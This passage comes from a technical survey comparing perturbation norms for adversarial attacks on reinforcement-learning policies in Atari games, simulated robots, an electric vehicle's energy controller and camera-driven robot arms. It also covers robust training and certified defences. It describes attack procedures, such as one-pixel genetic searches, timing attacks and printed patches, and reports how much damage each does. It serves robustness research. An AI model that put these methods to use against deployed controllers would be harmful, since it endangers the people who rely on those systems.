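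The L2 perturbations give some evidence that different networks are most sensitive to the same pixels. An L2 attack changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so a picture of the perturbation also shows the gradient. On a Pong screen, the perturbations from the imitator and the assessor looked much like those from the benchmark agent. The psychic's perturbations stood out around the ball and paddles, though less sharply. An L1 attack would need this kind of agreement to transfer well.

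### Attacks on one to ten pixels

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) limited the number of pixels changed (an L0 budget) instead of the size of the changes. Each changed pixel could take any of the 256 brightness levels. They attacked policies trained with DQN and three actor-critic algorithms (PPO, A2C and ACKTR) in six games: Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and BeamRider.

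Their attacker has no gradient. It can only submit screens to the policy and read the action probabilities (a softmax supplies these for DQN), so it uses a genetic algorithm:

1. Generate ten candidates, each a list of pixel positions and new values.
2. Score each candidate by the probability of the strongest rival action minus the probability of the original action.
3. Keep the best two candidates, and produce new ones by combining and randomly altering the candidates.
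4. Repeat until a score is positive, which means that the policy's top action has changed, or until the attacker has used 400 queries.

Qu and colleagues attacked only the frames where the policy was more certain than average. Changing one pixel cut the return in Breakout by more than half for all four algorithms. In Qbert, changing two pixels reduced the DQN policy's score from 10,000 to 0. In most of the games, changing four pixels or fewer almost completely fooled the policies.

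These budgets are very small on the matched L1 scale. Changing one pixel across its full range corresponds to an ε of about 0.000035 in one of the four stacked frames, or 0.00014 in all four. Qu and colleagues don't specify whether they altered one frame or all of them. Changing four pixels in all four frames corresponds to 0.00057, still below the 0.001 at which Huang and colleagues found large drops in score. These figures are upper bounds, because an attack may not change a pixel by its full range.

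The same one-pixel attack far exceeds the matched L2 and L∞ limits at ε = 0.001. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that small L1 perturbations are dangerous, but it provides little evidence about L2 or L∞. It also doesn't show how the norms rank, because the researchers did not run a full-screen attack on the same policies.

Huang and colleagues' L1 attack could change 28 values at ε = 0.001 and might have needed most of them. Qu and colleagues' results weaken that doubt, because in several of the games they tested, changing far fewer values was enough, even for an attacker who had to find them by trial and error.

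### Choosing the moment

The budgets so far apply to each input separately, but an attacker can also save effort by leaving most inputs alone. Kos and Song compared three ways of doing this with FGSM. (They give ε as 0.001 in the text and 0.005 in the figures.)

Perturbing only every tenth frame was not very effective. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the next nine worked as well as computing one for every frame. The most efficient method perturbed a frame only when the critic's estimate of the expected return was above 1.4, which tends to happen shortly before the policy wins a point. This method perturbed about 120 frames per game, compared with 125 for the attack on only every tenth frame, but did much more damage.

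Qu and colleagues attacked only the frames where the policy's uncertainty fell below a threshold. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the action probabilities divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1. In Pong, uncertainty is low when the ball is close to the paddle and high when it is far away. The method thus finds the moments when a wrong move is damaging without any game-specific knowledge.

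One-pixel attacks on an average of six out of about 535 frames cut the DQN policy's score in Breakout from 224 to 13.7. The PPO policy's score fell sharply with 27 attacked frames. A Breakout game has five lives, so six frames is little more than one attack per life. Averaged over the whole game, the attack on the DQN policy corresponds to an ε of about 0.0000004 on the matched L1 scale.

The frame count depends partly on the attack's success, since missed balls end the game early and leave fewer frames to attack. The certainty threshold also affects the algorithms differently. The softmax can give DQN's actions nearly equal probabilities, so few frames count as certain. This may be why the DQN policies in Pong and Seaquest seemed to resist the attack until the threshold was almost 1.

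Good timing helps both an L∞ attacker and one who changes a single pixel, so a fair comparison of norms would give both the same choice of frames. Neither attacker needs to start a new search from scratch on each attacked frame. When Qu and colleagues started a search with the pixel that had worked on the previous attacked frame, it usually finished much faster, and sometimes that pixel worked without any further search.

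### Which pixels matter?

An attack on a few pixels can succeed only if the policy is much more sensitive to some pixels than to others. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) measured this sensitivity directly, without comparing norms. Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and, if the policy then chose a different action, recorded how much worse that action was according to the policy's Q-values for the original input. Pixels that didn't change the action scored zero.

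She summarized each map of scores by dividing its L1 norm by its L2 norm. Squaring that ratio gives the effective number of sensitive pixels, out of the 84 × 84 = 7,056 on the screen.

| Game | L1 norm / L2 norm | Effective number of pixels | Share of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 2,887 | 41% |
| Pong | 49.8 | 2,480 | 35% |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 1,475 | 21% |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 1,099 | 16% |

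Scores that followed a bell curve centred on zero would give 64%. Sensitivity in these ordinary policies is more concentrated than that, which favours L1, but it extends beyond a few dozen pixels. In a Pong policy trained to resist L∞ attacks, the effective number was only about four. The test probably misses some sensitive pixels because it sets each pixel to zero, which can only darken it. For example, it doesn't change black background pixels, where an attacker would paint a fake ball.

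In RoadRunner, the most sensitive pixels were in a part of the screen that the player's character can't even reach, so changing them would not create a false object in the character's path. The fake ball in Pong is therefore a poor guide to what L1 attacks look like in general. Some probably exploit pixels that mean nothing to a human player.

### When the attacker can't use the whole budget

A larger perturbation budget can make a real attack less effective, though it can never hurt a perfect attacker, who could ignore the extra allowance. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, trained a second neural network to perturb the screens of eight DQN agents playing Pong. The perturbations had to make each agent pursue a new goal, hitting the central fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not it won the point.

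The attack made the manipulated agents hit the centre about as often as agents trained from scratch to do so. As the researchers raised the L2 limit, the number of hits rose at first. At the largest limits, the results varied much more from run to run, and the researchers suspect that the attacking network's training had become unstable.

Tretschk and colleagues' ε is easy to misread because they multiplied it by d instead of √d to get the L2 limit. Their main setting of 10⁻⁴ allows an L2 length of 2.8, which is equivalent to ε = 0.017 using √d. They report that perturbations of this size are visible but wouldn't interfere with a human player. The improvement they describe occurred between no attack and an L2 length of 0.28, equivalent to ε = 0.0017 using √d.

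*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) gives a clearer case of wasted perturbation budget, though in image classifiers. It compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 by reinforcement learning with networks trained by standard supervised learning. The table shows the share of images that each type of network classified correctly under PGD.

| Attack | Trained on labels | Trained by reinforcement learning |
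|---|---|---|
| L2 limit of 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| L∞ limit of 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |

Reinforcement learning appears to protect policies strongly against L2 attacks but hardly at all against L∞ attacks. The study's explanation is that reinforcement learning makes the gradient unreliable, which disrupts L2 attacks more because L∞ attacks use only the signs of the gradient's components.

But the protection under L2 can't be real if both limits refer to brightness values from 0 to 1. A perturbation within the L∞ limit of 8/255 has an L2 norm of at most 1.74, so the L2 limit of 7.0 allows it too. A perfect L2 attack would therefore have done at least as well as the L∞ attack, leaving at most 15.76% of pictures correctly labelled. The L2 attack fell short because PGD failed to find perturbations that the limit allowed. The targets were not game-playing policies, but the same mistake could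 easily affect a comparison of norms on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Why attacks on a few pixels are hard to optimize

Attackers who change only a few pixels have an even harder search, because they change each pixel by a large amount, and the gradient is a less reliable guide to large changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of image classifiers, proves that for a grey pixel, the gradient's straight-line prediction is wrong by at most half of λ, where λ measures how quickly the slope can change as that pixel changes. If the predicted gain is smaller than this bound, the attacker can't be sure that the change will help.

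The study then measured the correlation between the predicted and true effects partway through an attack. It was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist L∞ or L2 attacks, −0.09 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet classifiers. The gradient was somewhat better at predicting whether a chosen pixel should become brighter or darker.

Among existing attacks, Sparse-PGD follows the gradient and accepts every step, even one that weakens the attack. Sparse-RS tries random pixels and keeps only changes that help, so the attack never gets weaker, but it ignores useful information from the gradient. GreedyPixel ranks the pixels by the gradient at the original image and never revises the order. The study's own attack, GRS, uses the gradient to suggest changes and keeps them only if they improve the true loss.

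The table shows the percentage of pictures that survived each attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. For sparse-PGD, it shows the result from the better of two versions.

| Classifier | Pixels allowed | GreedyPixel | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 61.1 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks | 20 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 58.0 |
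| ImageNet, trained against L∞ attacks | 50 | 58.6 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 26.4 |

Testing the ordinary classifier only with GreedyPixel would suggest that it withstands five-pixel attacks on 61% of pictures, when the true figure is at most 6%. The most important part of GRS is that it keeps only the changes that help the attack. When it accepted every change instead, between 9 and 29 percentage points more pictures survived.

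Older results on game-playing policies may understate the danger of sparse attacks. Like GreedyPixel, Huang and colleagues' L1 attack ranks the inputs once, by the gradient at the original screen, and then fills them in order. Qu and colleagues used a safer method, selecting candidates by their true effect on the policy, but they stopped after 400 queries per frame, whereas GRS ran for up to 10,000 steps. The L∞ attack has much less room for improvement at ε = 0.001, because the linear approximation is more reliable for such small changes. Better optimization would therefore probably widen L1's lead on the matched scale, at least where the policy's score can still fall.

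### Attacks since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run L1, L2 and L∞ attacks on the same game-playing policies. Recent work tests newer agents and usually uses only L∞ limits. In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, a world-model agent, in 26 Atari games. A world-model agent learns to predict how its environment will develop and trains its policy on those predictions. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four related agents on 20 simulated robotics and control tasks, also with L∞ limits only. Attacks early in an episode were especially harmful to these agents, which carry a memory of past observations.

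Guo and colleagues built a program that chooses among five attacks and adjusts settings such as the number of steps, the number of restarts and ε, according to how much each trial hurts the agent. On the Atari games, this raised the normalized drop in reward from 0.497 to 1.034. Some of the gain may come from choosing a larger ε. Even so, attacks under the same norm can evidently differ greatly in strength, so a comparison using only one attack per norm may reflect differences between the attacks more than differences between the norms.

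Two older studies, *Investigating Vulnerabilities* and its companion *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), come closer to a comparison on Atari. The companion uses Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and an "elastic-net" version that also penalizes the L1 norm. The elastic-net perturbations are sparser at a similar L2 length, and matching the lengths this way removes L1's advantage. However, the study was meant to find the directions in which policies are sensitive, not to rank the two attacks by the damage they do.

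Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, measured how often a detector caught six attacks on Atari policies, including FGSM, the L2 attack and the elastic-net attack. The detector takes a small step from the current screen and checks how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction, because the loss tends to curve differently around an attacked screen. If the returns were also recorded, the same experiment could show which norm's attacks do the most damage for a given chance of being caught.

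## Does the choice of norm matter in the same way for robots and vehicles?

Many policies for robots and vehicles receive a short list of physical quantities instead of a screen image. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward, the list has 11 numbers: the height and angle of the torso, the angles of three joints, the torso's forward and vertical speeds, its angular velocity, and the angular velocities of the joints.

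The choice of norm can matter less when a policy has fewer inputs. Under the linear approximation, a matched L1 attack beats an L∞ attack by a factor equal to the steepest slope divided by the mean slope. This factor can't exceed the number of inputs, d, and it reaches d only if all but one of the slopes are zero. The L1 advantage is therefore at most 11 on Hopper. On an Atari screen it is at most 28,224, although the brightness range lowers that limit to 1,000 at ε = 0.001. The L2 attack can beat the L∞ attack by at most a factor of √d, which is 3.3 for Hopper and 168 for Atari. If Hopper's slopes followed a bell curve, the L1 attack would typically do a little over twice as well as the L∞ attack.

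### A delivery vehicle's energy controller

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems*, tried the three attacks of Huang and colleagues on a policy with only seven inputs. The policy, a DQN, helps to run an electric delivery vehicle with a small engine that recharges its battery. The policy is meant to keep fuel use as low as possible without letting the charge fall below 10%. The engine starts when the charge drops below a reference level, which depends on the expected trip length. The policy raises or lowers that expected length by 5 or 10, or leaves it unchanged.

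The inputs are the time and distance travelled, the battery charge, the fuel used, two GPS coordinates and the current expected trip length, each scaled from 0 to 1. The vehicle sends them to a policy in the cloud, and the attacker alters them on the way. At ε = 0.05, the matched limits are 0.05 for L∞, 0.13 for L2 and 0.35 for L1, and the L1 attack applies its full 0.35 to one input.

Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over 52 recorded trips. All three attacks did more damage than random noise, and L1 did the most damage in most cases. They warn that the L1 attack is much easier to detect. For example, if it targeted the battery charge, the reading would be off by about a third of its range.

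An ideal L1 attacker never does worse on matched budgets, so the exceptions must come from the one-step method, which is least reliable for large changes. Wang and colleagues' formula for the L1 attack also always increases the chosen input, even where the slope is negative and an increase would lower the loss. If their program did the same, their results understate the strength of the L1 attack.

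The other two attacks were harmful. On a 40-mile trip that needed no fuel, the L2 attack at ε = 0.05 made the vehicle burn 2.65 litres. On a 50-mile trip, the L∞ attack at ε = 0.02 led the policy to shorten its expected distance when it should have lengthened it.

On Atari, L1 attacks lost little strength when the attacker computed them on a policy trained by a different algorithm. In the vehicle, all three attacks weakened when transferred, and they weakened more if the attacker's policy came from a different algorithm. But when the input is short, an attacker who can query the policy hardly needs transfer. With seven inputs, the attacker can estimate the gradient in 14 queries by slightly raising and lowering each input. An L∞ attack based on such estimates did almost exactly as well as one based on the true gradient. The same procedure on an Atari screen would take 56,448 queries for every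 decision.

### Metres, radians and metres per second

The values on an Atari screen all measure brightness, so a change of 0.01 means the same thing at every pixel. A robot's inputs have different units. If Hopper's policy takes heights in metres and angles in radians, an L∞ limit of 0.1 allows an error of 10 centimetres in height and 5.7 degrees in angle. If an engineer records the angles in degrees instead, the same limit allows an error of only a tenth of a degree. L1 and L2 limits also combine errors in metres and radians into one total, which is odd because the units differ.

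The units can even determine which input an L1 attacker changes. Suppose the loss rises by 6 for each metre of error in height and by 2 for each radian of error in angle. With an L1 limit of 0.4, the attacker changes the height and raises the loss by 2.4. If height is given in centimetres for the same robot and policy, the loss rises by only 0.06 for each centimetre of error, so the attacker changes the angle instead and raises the loss by 0.8.

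Scaling every input by its range, as Wang and colleagues did, removes the units. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) scales actions as well as observations, so a noise setting of 0.05 is a share of each quantity's physical range. Noise of the same relative size can still do very different amounts of harm depending on where it is added. In one of the paper's tests, a PPO policy drives a simulated car to a goal, and an episode counts as a failure if the car misses the goal or breaks its safety limit. The policy failed in 20% of episodes both without noise and with action noise of 0.10, but in 75% with observation noise of only 0.05.

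Those errors were random, but an attacker's budget raises the same problem. A sensor's range may also be far wider than the values the robot normally encounters, so a few per cent of the sensor's range could be a large error for one input and a trivial one for another.

### Equal changes to different inputs

Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, measured how much a perturbation's effect depends on which input it changes. They added a constant to one input at a time of a PPO policy for Hopper, throughout each episode. Without the added constant, the policy's average total reward was 3,548. The table shows the average total reward over 20 episodes when the constant was added to each of four of the 11 inputs.

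| Input changed | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso angle | 3,581 | 3,576 | 3,469 | 3,584 |
| Torso height | 3,283 | 2,169 | 1,501 | 1,094 |
| Vertical speed | 3,435 | 3,035 | 1,968 | 995 |
| Torso angular velocity | 3,476 | 3,396 | 1,627 | 415 |

A perturbation with only one nonzero entry has the same size in L∞, L2 and L1, so all the changes in a column are equal under all three norms. Yet a change of 0.4 does no harm when applied to the torso angle and removes 88% of the reward when applied to the angular velocity.

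Which input is most vulnerable also depends on the size of the change. Up to 0.3, errors in height do the most damage, but at 0.4, errors in angular velocity and vertical speed both do more. An L1 attacker who ranks the inputs by their slopes at the true state could easily pick the wrong one for a large budget. The experiment covers only constant increases, so decreases or changes that vary from step to step might produce a different ranking.

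### The same limit for different policies

The damage an attack can do within an L∞ limit also depends on the policy. Chen and colleagues attacked four kinds of policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and recorded the largest loss of discounted return from any of four attacks. PPO is the ordinary training method, and the other three add protection against altered observations.

| Policy | Return without attack | Loss at 0.05 | Loss at 0.10 | Loss at 0.15 | Loss at 0.20 |
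|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 421.5 | 84.8 | 253.5 | 321.2 | 399.2 |
| ATLA-PPO | 345.7 | 32.6 | 102.0 | 171.9 | 259.1 |
| WocaR-PPO | 331.4 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| SA-PPO | 349.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 9.7 | 11.6 |

At a limit of 0.20, the ordinary policy loses 95% of its return and SA-PPO loses 3%. The losses help rank the policies, but they don't establish whether 0.20 is a large error for HalfCheetah, because that depends on which policy is running.

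The damage also depends on the attack method. At the same limit of 0.20, random errors lowered the PPO policy's score by 100 points, while PA-AD, the most damaging attack, lowered it by 399. PA-AD trains a second policy to choose which wrong action to aim for, then searches for an observation that produces it.

### A separate limit for each input and state

Chen and colleagues instead propose basing the limits on the harm an attack could cause. The user chooses β, the largest acceptable loss of discounted return, and the method looks for the largest limits that keep the worst-case loss within β. Each input has a separate limit in each state. For instance, a robot that is about to fall should get tighter limits than one that is stable.

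The exact problem is too hard to solve, partly because an attacked robot visits states that it would otherwise never reach. Chen and colleagues therefore use the states that the robot visits without an attack, and add a penalty for changes that greatly alter the policy's action probabilities. The limit for input i in state s is then approximately

r_i(s) = (κ − |g_i(s)|) / M_i(s).

Here g_i(s) is the slope, or how fast the policy's actions get better or worse as the input changes. M_i(s) combines the curvature with the penalty, and κ, which grows with β, is a single number for the whole policy. Inputs with steep slopes or strong curvature get small limits.

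If we divide each change by its own limit, the separate limits become a single L∞ limit of 1. The method therefore scales the inputs, with a scale that changes from state to state. The same scale could be used for L1 and L2 budgets, but Chen and colleagues tested only a separate limit for each change.

With β set to 20 on HalfCheetah, the largest losses for the four policies ranged from 4 to 20 points, a much narrower spread than under a shared L∞ limit. The loss stayed within β in 77% of the 48 combinations of robot, policy and β, and within 1.25β in 85%.

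Some of the misses were large. With β at 40, an ATLA-PPO policy for Hopper lost 128 of its 258 points. Raising the weight of the penalty from 0.0075 to 0.02 cut that loss to 18 points, so the result depends heavily on a setting the user has to tune for each robot and training method. The method also needs a second network, trained alongside the policy, to estimate how good each action is.

Discounted return understates the harm of an attack, because at γ = 0.99 a reward that arrives 200 steps later counts for only 13% of its value. With β at 20, PA-AD reduced the discounted return of Hopper's SA-PPO policy by only 7 points out of 256, while the undiscounted reward fell 44%, from 3,203 to 1,803.

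The method finds the "largest" limits by maximizing their sum over all the inputs, which again adds metres to radians. Changing the unit of one input would therefore change the limits for the others.

A more basic difficulty is that the limits reflect the policy's weaknesses, not the attacker's abilities. An attacker who controls the angular velocity sensor can report any value, however sensitive the policy is to it. Separate limits would model an attacker better if they were based on the sensors, for instance on the largest error each could report without raising an alarm.

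### Budgets on actions and over time

An attacker with access to a robot's motors can change its actions instead of its observations. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) studied budgets for this kind of attack in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. One norm divides the budget between time steps, and another divides each step's share between the robot's controls.

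Their simpler attack gives every step the same budget, b. Their look-ahead attack has a total budget, B, for a window of H steps:

1. Simulate the next H steps in a copy of the environment and use the gradient to compute a harmful change to each action.
2. Fit the sizes of those H changes to the budget B under an L1 or L2 limit. This sets each step's share.
3. Fit the change at each step to its share, again under an L1 or L2 limit. This divides it between the controls.
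4. Apply the first change, subtract its size from B, and plan again for the remaining steps.

The look-ahead attack generally did more damage when b was set to B/H, which gave both attacks the same total budget. The test environments included Lunar Lander, in which a policy lands a spacecraft by firing engines that push it up or sideways.

Attacks with L2 limits over time did more damage than those with L1 limits. The L1 attacks mostly came in a few strong bursts, and in one Lunar Lander episode they stopped after about 30 steps. They tended to shut off the upward thrust, but the policy could often fire the engine again before the spacecraft crashed. The L2 attacks were weaker at any one moment but rarely paused, which gave the policy no time to recover.

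The L2 and L1 limits were not equally strict, although both used B = 4. With H = 5, the L2 limit lets the attacker plan five changes of 1.79 each, while the L1 limit allows only five of 0.8. Subtracting each change from B keeps the total actually used within 4 under either norm, so the comparison is fairer than these figures suggest, but the L2 attacker can still use more of the budget early in the window.

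L1 also worked less well as a limit for dividing the budget between controls. In tests on a PPO policy for Lunar Lander with H = 5, Lee and colleagues measured how much more damage the look-ahead attack did than the simpler one. This difference kept growing with B under an L2 limit on the controls, but stopped growing once B passed 3 under an L1 limit. The L1 attack put most of its budget into one control, and once an engine is off, pushing its control further does no more harm.

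Concentrating an attack in time worked much better in the game Breakout, where one-pixel changes to about six frames ruined a DQN policy's score. A player who misses the ball loses a life and can't win it back. A spacecraft that drifts off course can often correct itself, so a brief attack has to push it past the point of recovery. The right norm over time therefore depends on whether the policy can recover from a single mistake. Lee and colleagues perturbed only actions, and left limits over time on observation perturbations to future work.

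### Patches and whole-image changes

Many newer robots rely on cameras, so their inputs again have thousands of values. A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as a request to put a bowl on a plate, and outputs the robot's movements. Attackers usually change the images in one of two ways. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) defines both for an attacker who wants the robot to carry out a different task than the user requested. A whole-image attack may change every value by up to ε, which is an L∞ limit, while a patch attack may replace the pixels in one region with any values.

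Patch attacks are limited by area. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) sets a maximum area and leaves the colours free, which is close to an L0 limit. The attacker has less freedom than under an L0 limit, though, because the changed pixels have to lie side by side. A single patch also has to work at different positions and from different viewpoints.

A conspicuous patch can have the same L1 norm, or total change, as a faint pattern over the whole image. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses patches of 50 × 50 pixels, which cover 5% of the 224 × 224 colour image that the widely used model OpenVLA receives. If a patch changes its 7,500 values by half the brightness range on average, the total change is 3,750. Spread evenly over the whole image, that is 0.025 per value, or about six brightness levels. The patch's L2 norm would be about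 four and a half times that of the faint pattern.

*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared whole-image and local attacks on OpenVLA in simulation. The attacker knows the weights of the part of the model that processes images, and uses PGD to push that part's output away from what the clean image would produce. The attacker may change either the whole image or only the tenth of it that the model attends to most, which is mainly the robot's arm. The table shows how often the robot failed its task, averaged over four sets of ten tasks. Without an attack, it failed 23.5% of the time.

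| L∞ limit | Random noise | Whole image | Most attended tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 24.3% | 39.2% | 39.1% |
| 4/255 | 25.2% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| 8/255 | 23.9% | 100% | 100% |

Restricting the attack to a tenth of the image did not weaken it. Most of the change that an L∞ limit allows was evidently unnecessary, so the model's sensitivity is concentrated in a small area, which suits an attack under an L1 limit. At 4/255, the total change made by the local attack is about a sixteenth of the estimate for a 50 × 50 patch.

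A visible patch with no limit on its colours also made the robot fail every time, so the failure rate doesn't distinguish the two attacks. Zhang, Tao and colleagues computed a new faint perturbation for every frame, at about 0.06 seconds per PGD step, whereas the patch took some 15 hours to train and then stayed the same.

Outside a simulator, patches have a clear advantage because an attacker can print them. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes an 18-centimetre square patch placed upright in the workspace of a real robot arm. The patch cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 100 trials on each of four tasks with a different arm. Printed patches cut the average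 success rate from 68.0% to 20.3%.

No printed object can shift every pixel by a chosen 4/255, so an attacker would need access to the camera's feed to do it. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (2024) made the same distinction for robot policies that generate movements by gradually removing noise, using whole-image changes for digital attacks and patches for physical ones.

As with Hopper's inputs, the location of a change can matter more than its size. In simulation, Zhang, Yang and colleagues attacked a version of OpenVLA that uses one camera facing the scene and another on the robot's wrist. On one set of tasks, the model succeeded 97.2% of the time without an attack. Success fell to 88.8% with a patch in the main camera's view and to 61.4% with one in the wrist camera's view. With patches in both views, it fell to 22.2%, a drop of 75 percentage points, compared with 44 for the two separate drops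 added together.

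## Does a policy trained to resist one norm resist the others?

Researchers have built most robust policies to withstand L∞ attacks. Such a policy may happen to resist other attacks, but a guarantee against L∞ attacks covers almost none of the perturbations that the matched L2 and L1 limits allow.

### Why L∞ is the usual choice

In the model that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, the adversary may show the policy any observation in a set B(s) around the true state s. Their theory works for any such set, including one with an L1 or L2 limit. In their experiments, B(s) contains every observation within L∞ distance ε of s. Chen and colleagues list four papers from 2020 to 2022 that train policies against altered observations, and all four use L∞.

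An L∞ limit is convenient because it gives each input value x its own range, from x − ε to x + ε. A program can pass these ranges through the network layer by layer to get lower and upper bounds on every Q-value. If the lower bound for the chosen action is above the upper bounds for all the others, no perturbation within the limit can change the action. RADIAL, one of the training methods tested in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023), penalizes a policy when these bounds overlap. Separate ranges work badly for a matched L1 limit because any one pixel could go from black to white. Every range would have to cover the full scale, even though the limit allows only about 28 such changes at ε = 0.001.

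SA-DQN, Zhang and colleagues' method for Q-networks, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

max { the largest value of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*), −c }.

Here a\* is the action the network prefers on the true screen, a is any other action, ŝ is any screen in B(s), and c is a small positive constant. Suppose the worst screen in B(s) gives a\* a Q-value of 0.46 and another action 0.48. The penalty is then 0.02, and training pushes the network to restore a\*'s lead. Once a\* leads by at least c on every screen in B(s), the penalty is constant and no longer affects training. The worst screen is hard to find exactly, so the researchers either search for it with PGD or compute a bound on the difference in Q-values.

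The table shows average scores under a ten-step PGD attack with an L∞ limit of 1/255, or one brightness level. The SA-DQN policies are the ones trained with PGD.

| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, attacked | SA-DQN, no attack | SA-DQN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,245 | 1,006 |

Attacking half of the frames during ordinary DQN training did not work. In Pong, the policy's score without an attack fell to 10.1, and it still lost every point under attack.

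These scores are not guarantees. Zhang and colleagues could not prove that any action taken by the PGD-trained SA-DQN policies was safe within the limit.

Later methods change the training but keep the L∞ limit. WocaR estimates the worst return an attacker could cause and trains the policy to improve it. CAR-DQN focuses on the largest error in the Q-values instead of the average. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains a policy and an adversary, holding one fixed while the other learns. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) builds the limit into the network, so that a small L∞ change to the input can change the output only slightly. On four simple control tasks, these networks generally scored higher under L∞ attack than the PPO policies they had learned from, especially at limits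 above 0.1.

### What a guarantee under one norm covers

Suppose we could prove that a policy withstands every perturbation within one of the matched limits at ε = 0.001. The table shows the largest attack of each kind that the proof would also cover on an Atari input, ignoring the brightness range.

| Proven limit | L∞ attacks up to | L2 attacks up to | L1 attacks up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
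| L2, 0.168 | 0.001 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| L1, 28.2 | 0.001 | 0.168 | 28.2 |

An L2 guarantee covers all of the matched L∞ budget but only 1/168 of the matched L1 budget, because an L1 attacker can put the entire change into one value. An L∞ guarantee doesn't cover a change of two brightness levels to a single pixel.

The brightness range caps the L2 length of the matched L1 attack at about 5.3, which helps the defender somewhat. An L2 guarantee would still need a radius about 32 times the matched L2 limit to cover that attack.

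There is some reason to doubt that L∞ training helps much against L1 attacks, although a policy may resist more than anyone can prove. In Korkmaz's 2021 test on Pong, a policy trained against L∞ attacks had its sensitivity concentrated in a few pixels, which is all an L1 attacker needs. The test did not include an L1 attack, so it doesn't show how much the score would fall.

### Gaussian noise and a budget for the whole game

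Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, obtained L2 guarantees with randomized smoothing, a technique already used for image classifiers. At each step, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value it observes and then acts on the result.

The attacker has one L2 budget, B, for the whole episode, so the squared changes across all frames can add up to at most B². The attacker can save the budget for the most important moments and react to what the agent has done so far. Earlier proofs for classifiers don't cover this attacker, because a later perturbation can depend on the noise in earlier frames. Kumar and colleagues proved a new version of the underlying statistical result that does.

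If the noisy policy wins with probability p when nobody attacks, it wins under any attack within the budget with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A policy that normally wins 90% of the time is sure to win at least 78% if B is half of σ, 61% if B equals σ, and 24% if B is twice σ.

Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so the guarantee depends on the L2 norm of the perturbation and not on how the attacker spreads the perturbation. In the proof's worst case, the attacker uses the whole budget on one value in the first frame.

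Large changes to single pixels use up an L2 budget quickly. Turning one pixel from black to white in one frame uses a budget of 1, while an L∞ attack that changes all 7,056 values in each of 100 frames by ε = 0.001 uses only 0.84. For a policy that normally wins 90% of the time, guaranteeing even a 50% chance of winning against the one-pixel change would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.78. Pixel values range only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would obscure the picture.

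Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Pong, Freeway and two simple control tasks. In Pong and in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent earned under attack. The Pong test ended after one point, or about 100 steps. The guarantees did not extend well to a full game, probably because the proof doesn't use the rules of Pong and so must also hold for a game in which one altered frame at the start decides every later point.

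The smoothed agents also did much better against a real attack than was guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the guarantee was too low or the attack too weak. Chen and colleagues add that such a guarantee applies to the policy with noise, not to the original one.

### When the norm changes the verdict

A defence that looks strong under one norm can look nearly useless under another. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, training image classifiers by reinforcement learning seemed to protect them well against L2 attacks with PGD but hardly at all against L∞ attacks.

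During training, the classifier received a reward of 1 for picking the right label, and half of the time it picked a label at random. According to the study, this randomness makes the gradient small and unreliable. During an attack, the gradient's length was about 0.1, compared with 0.6 for ordinary training. Successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about −0.2, compared with 0.8, so each step partly undid the one before.

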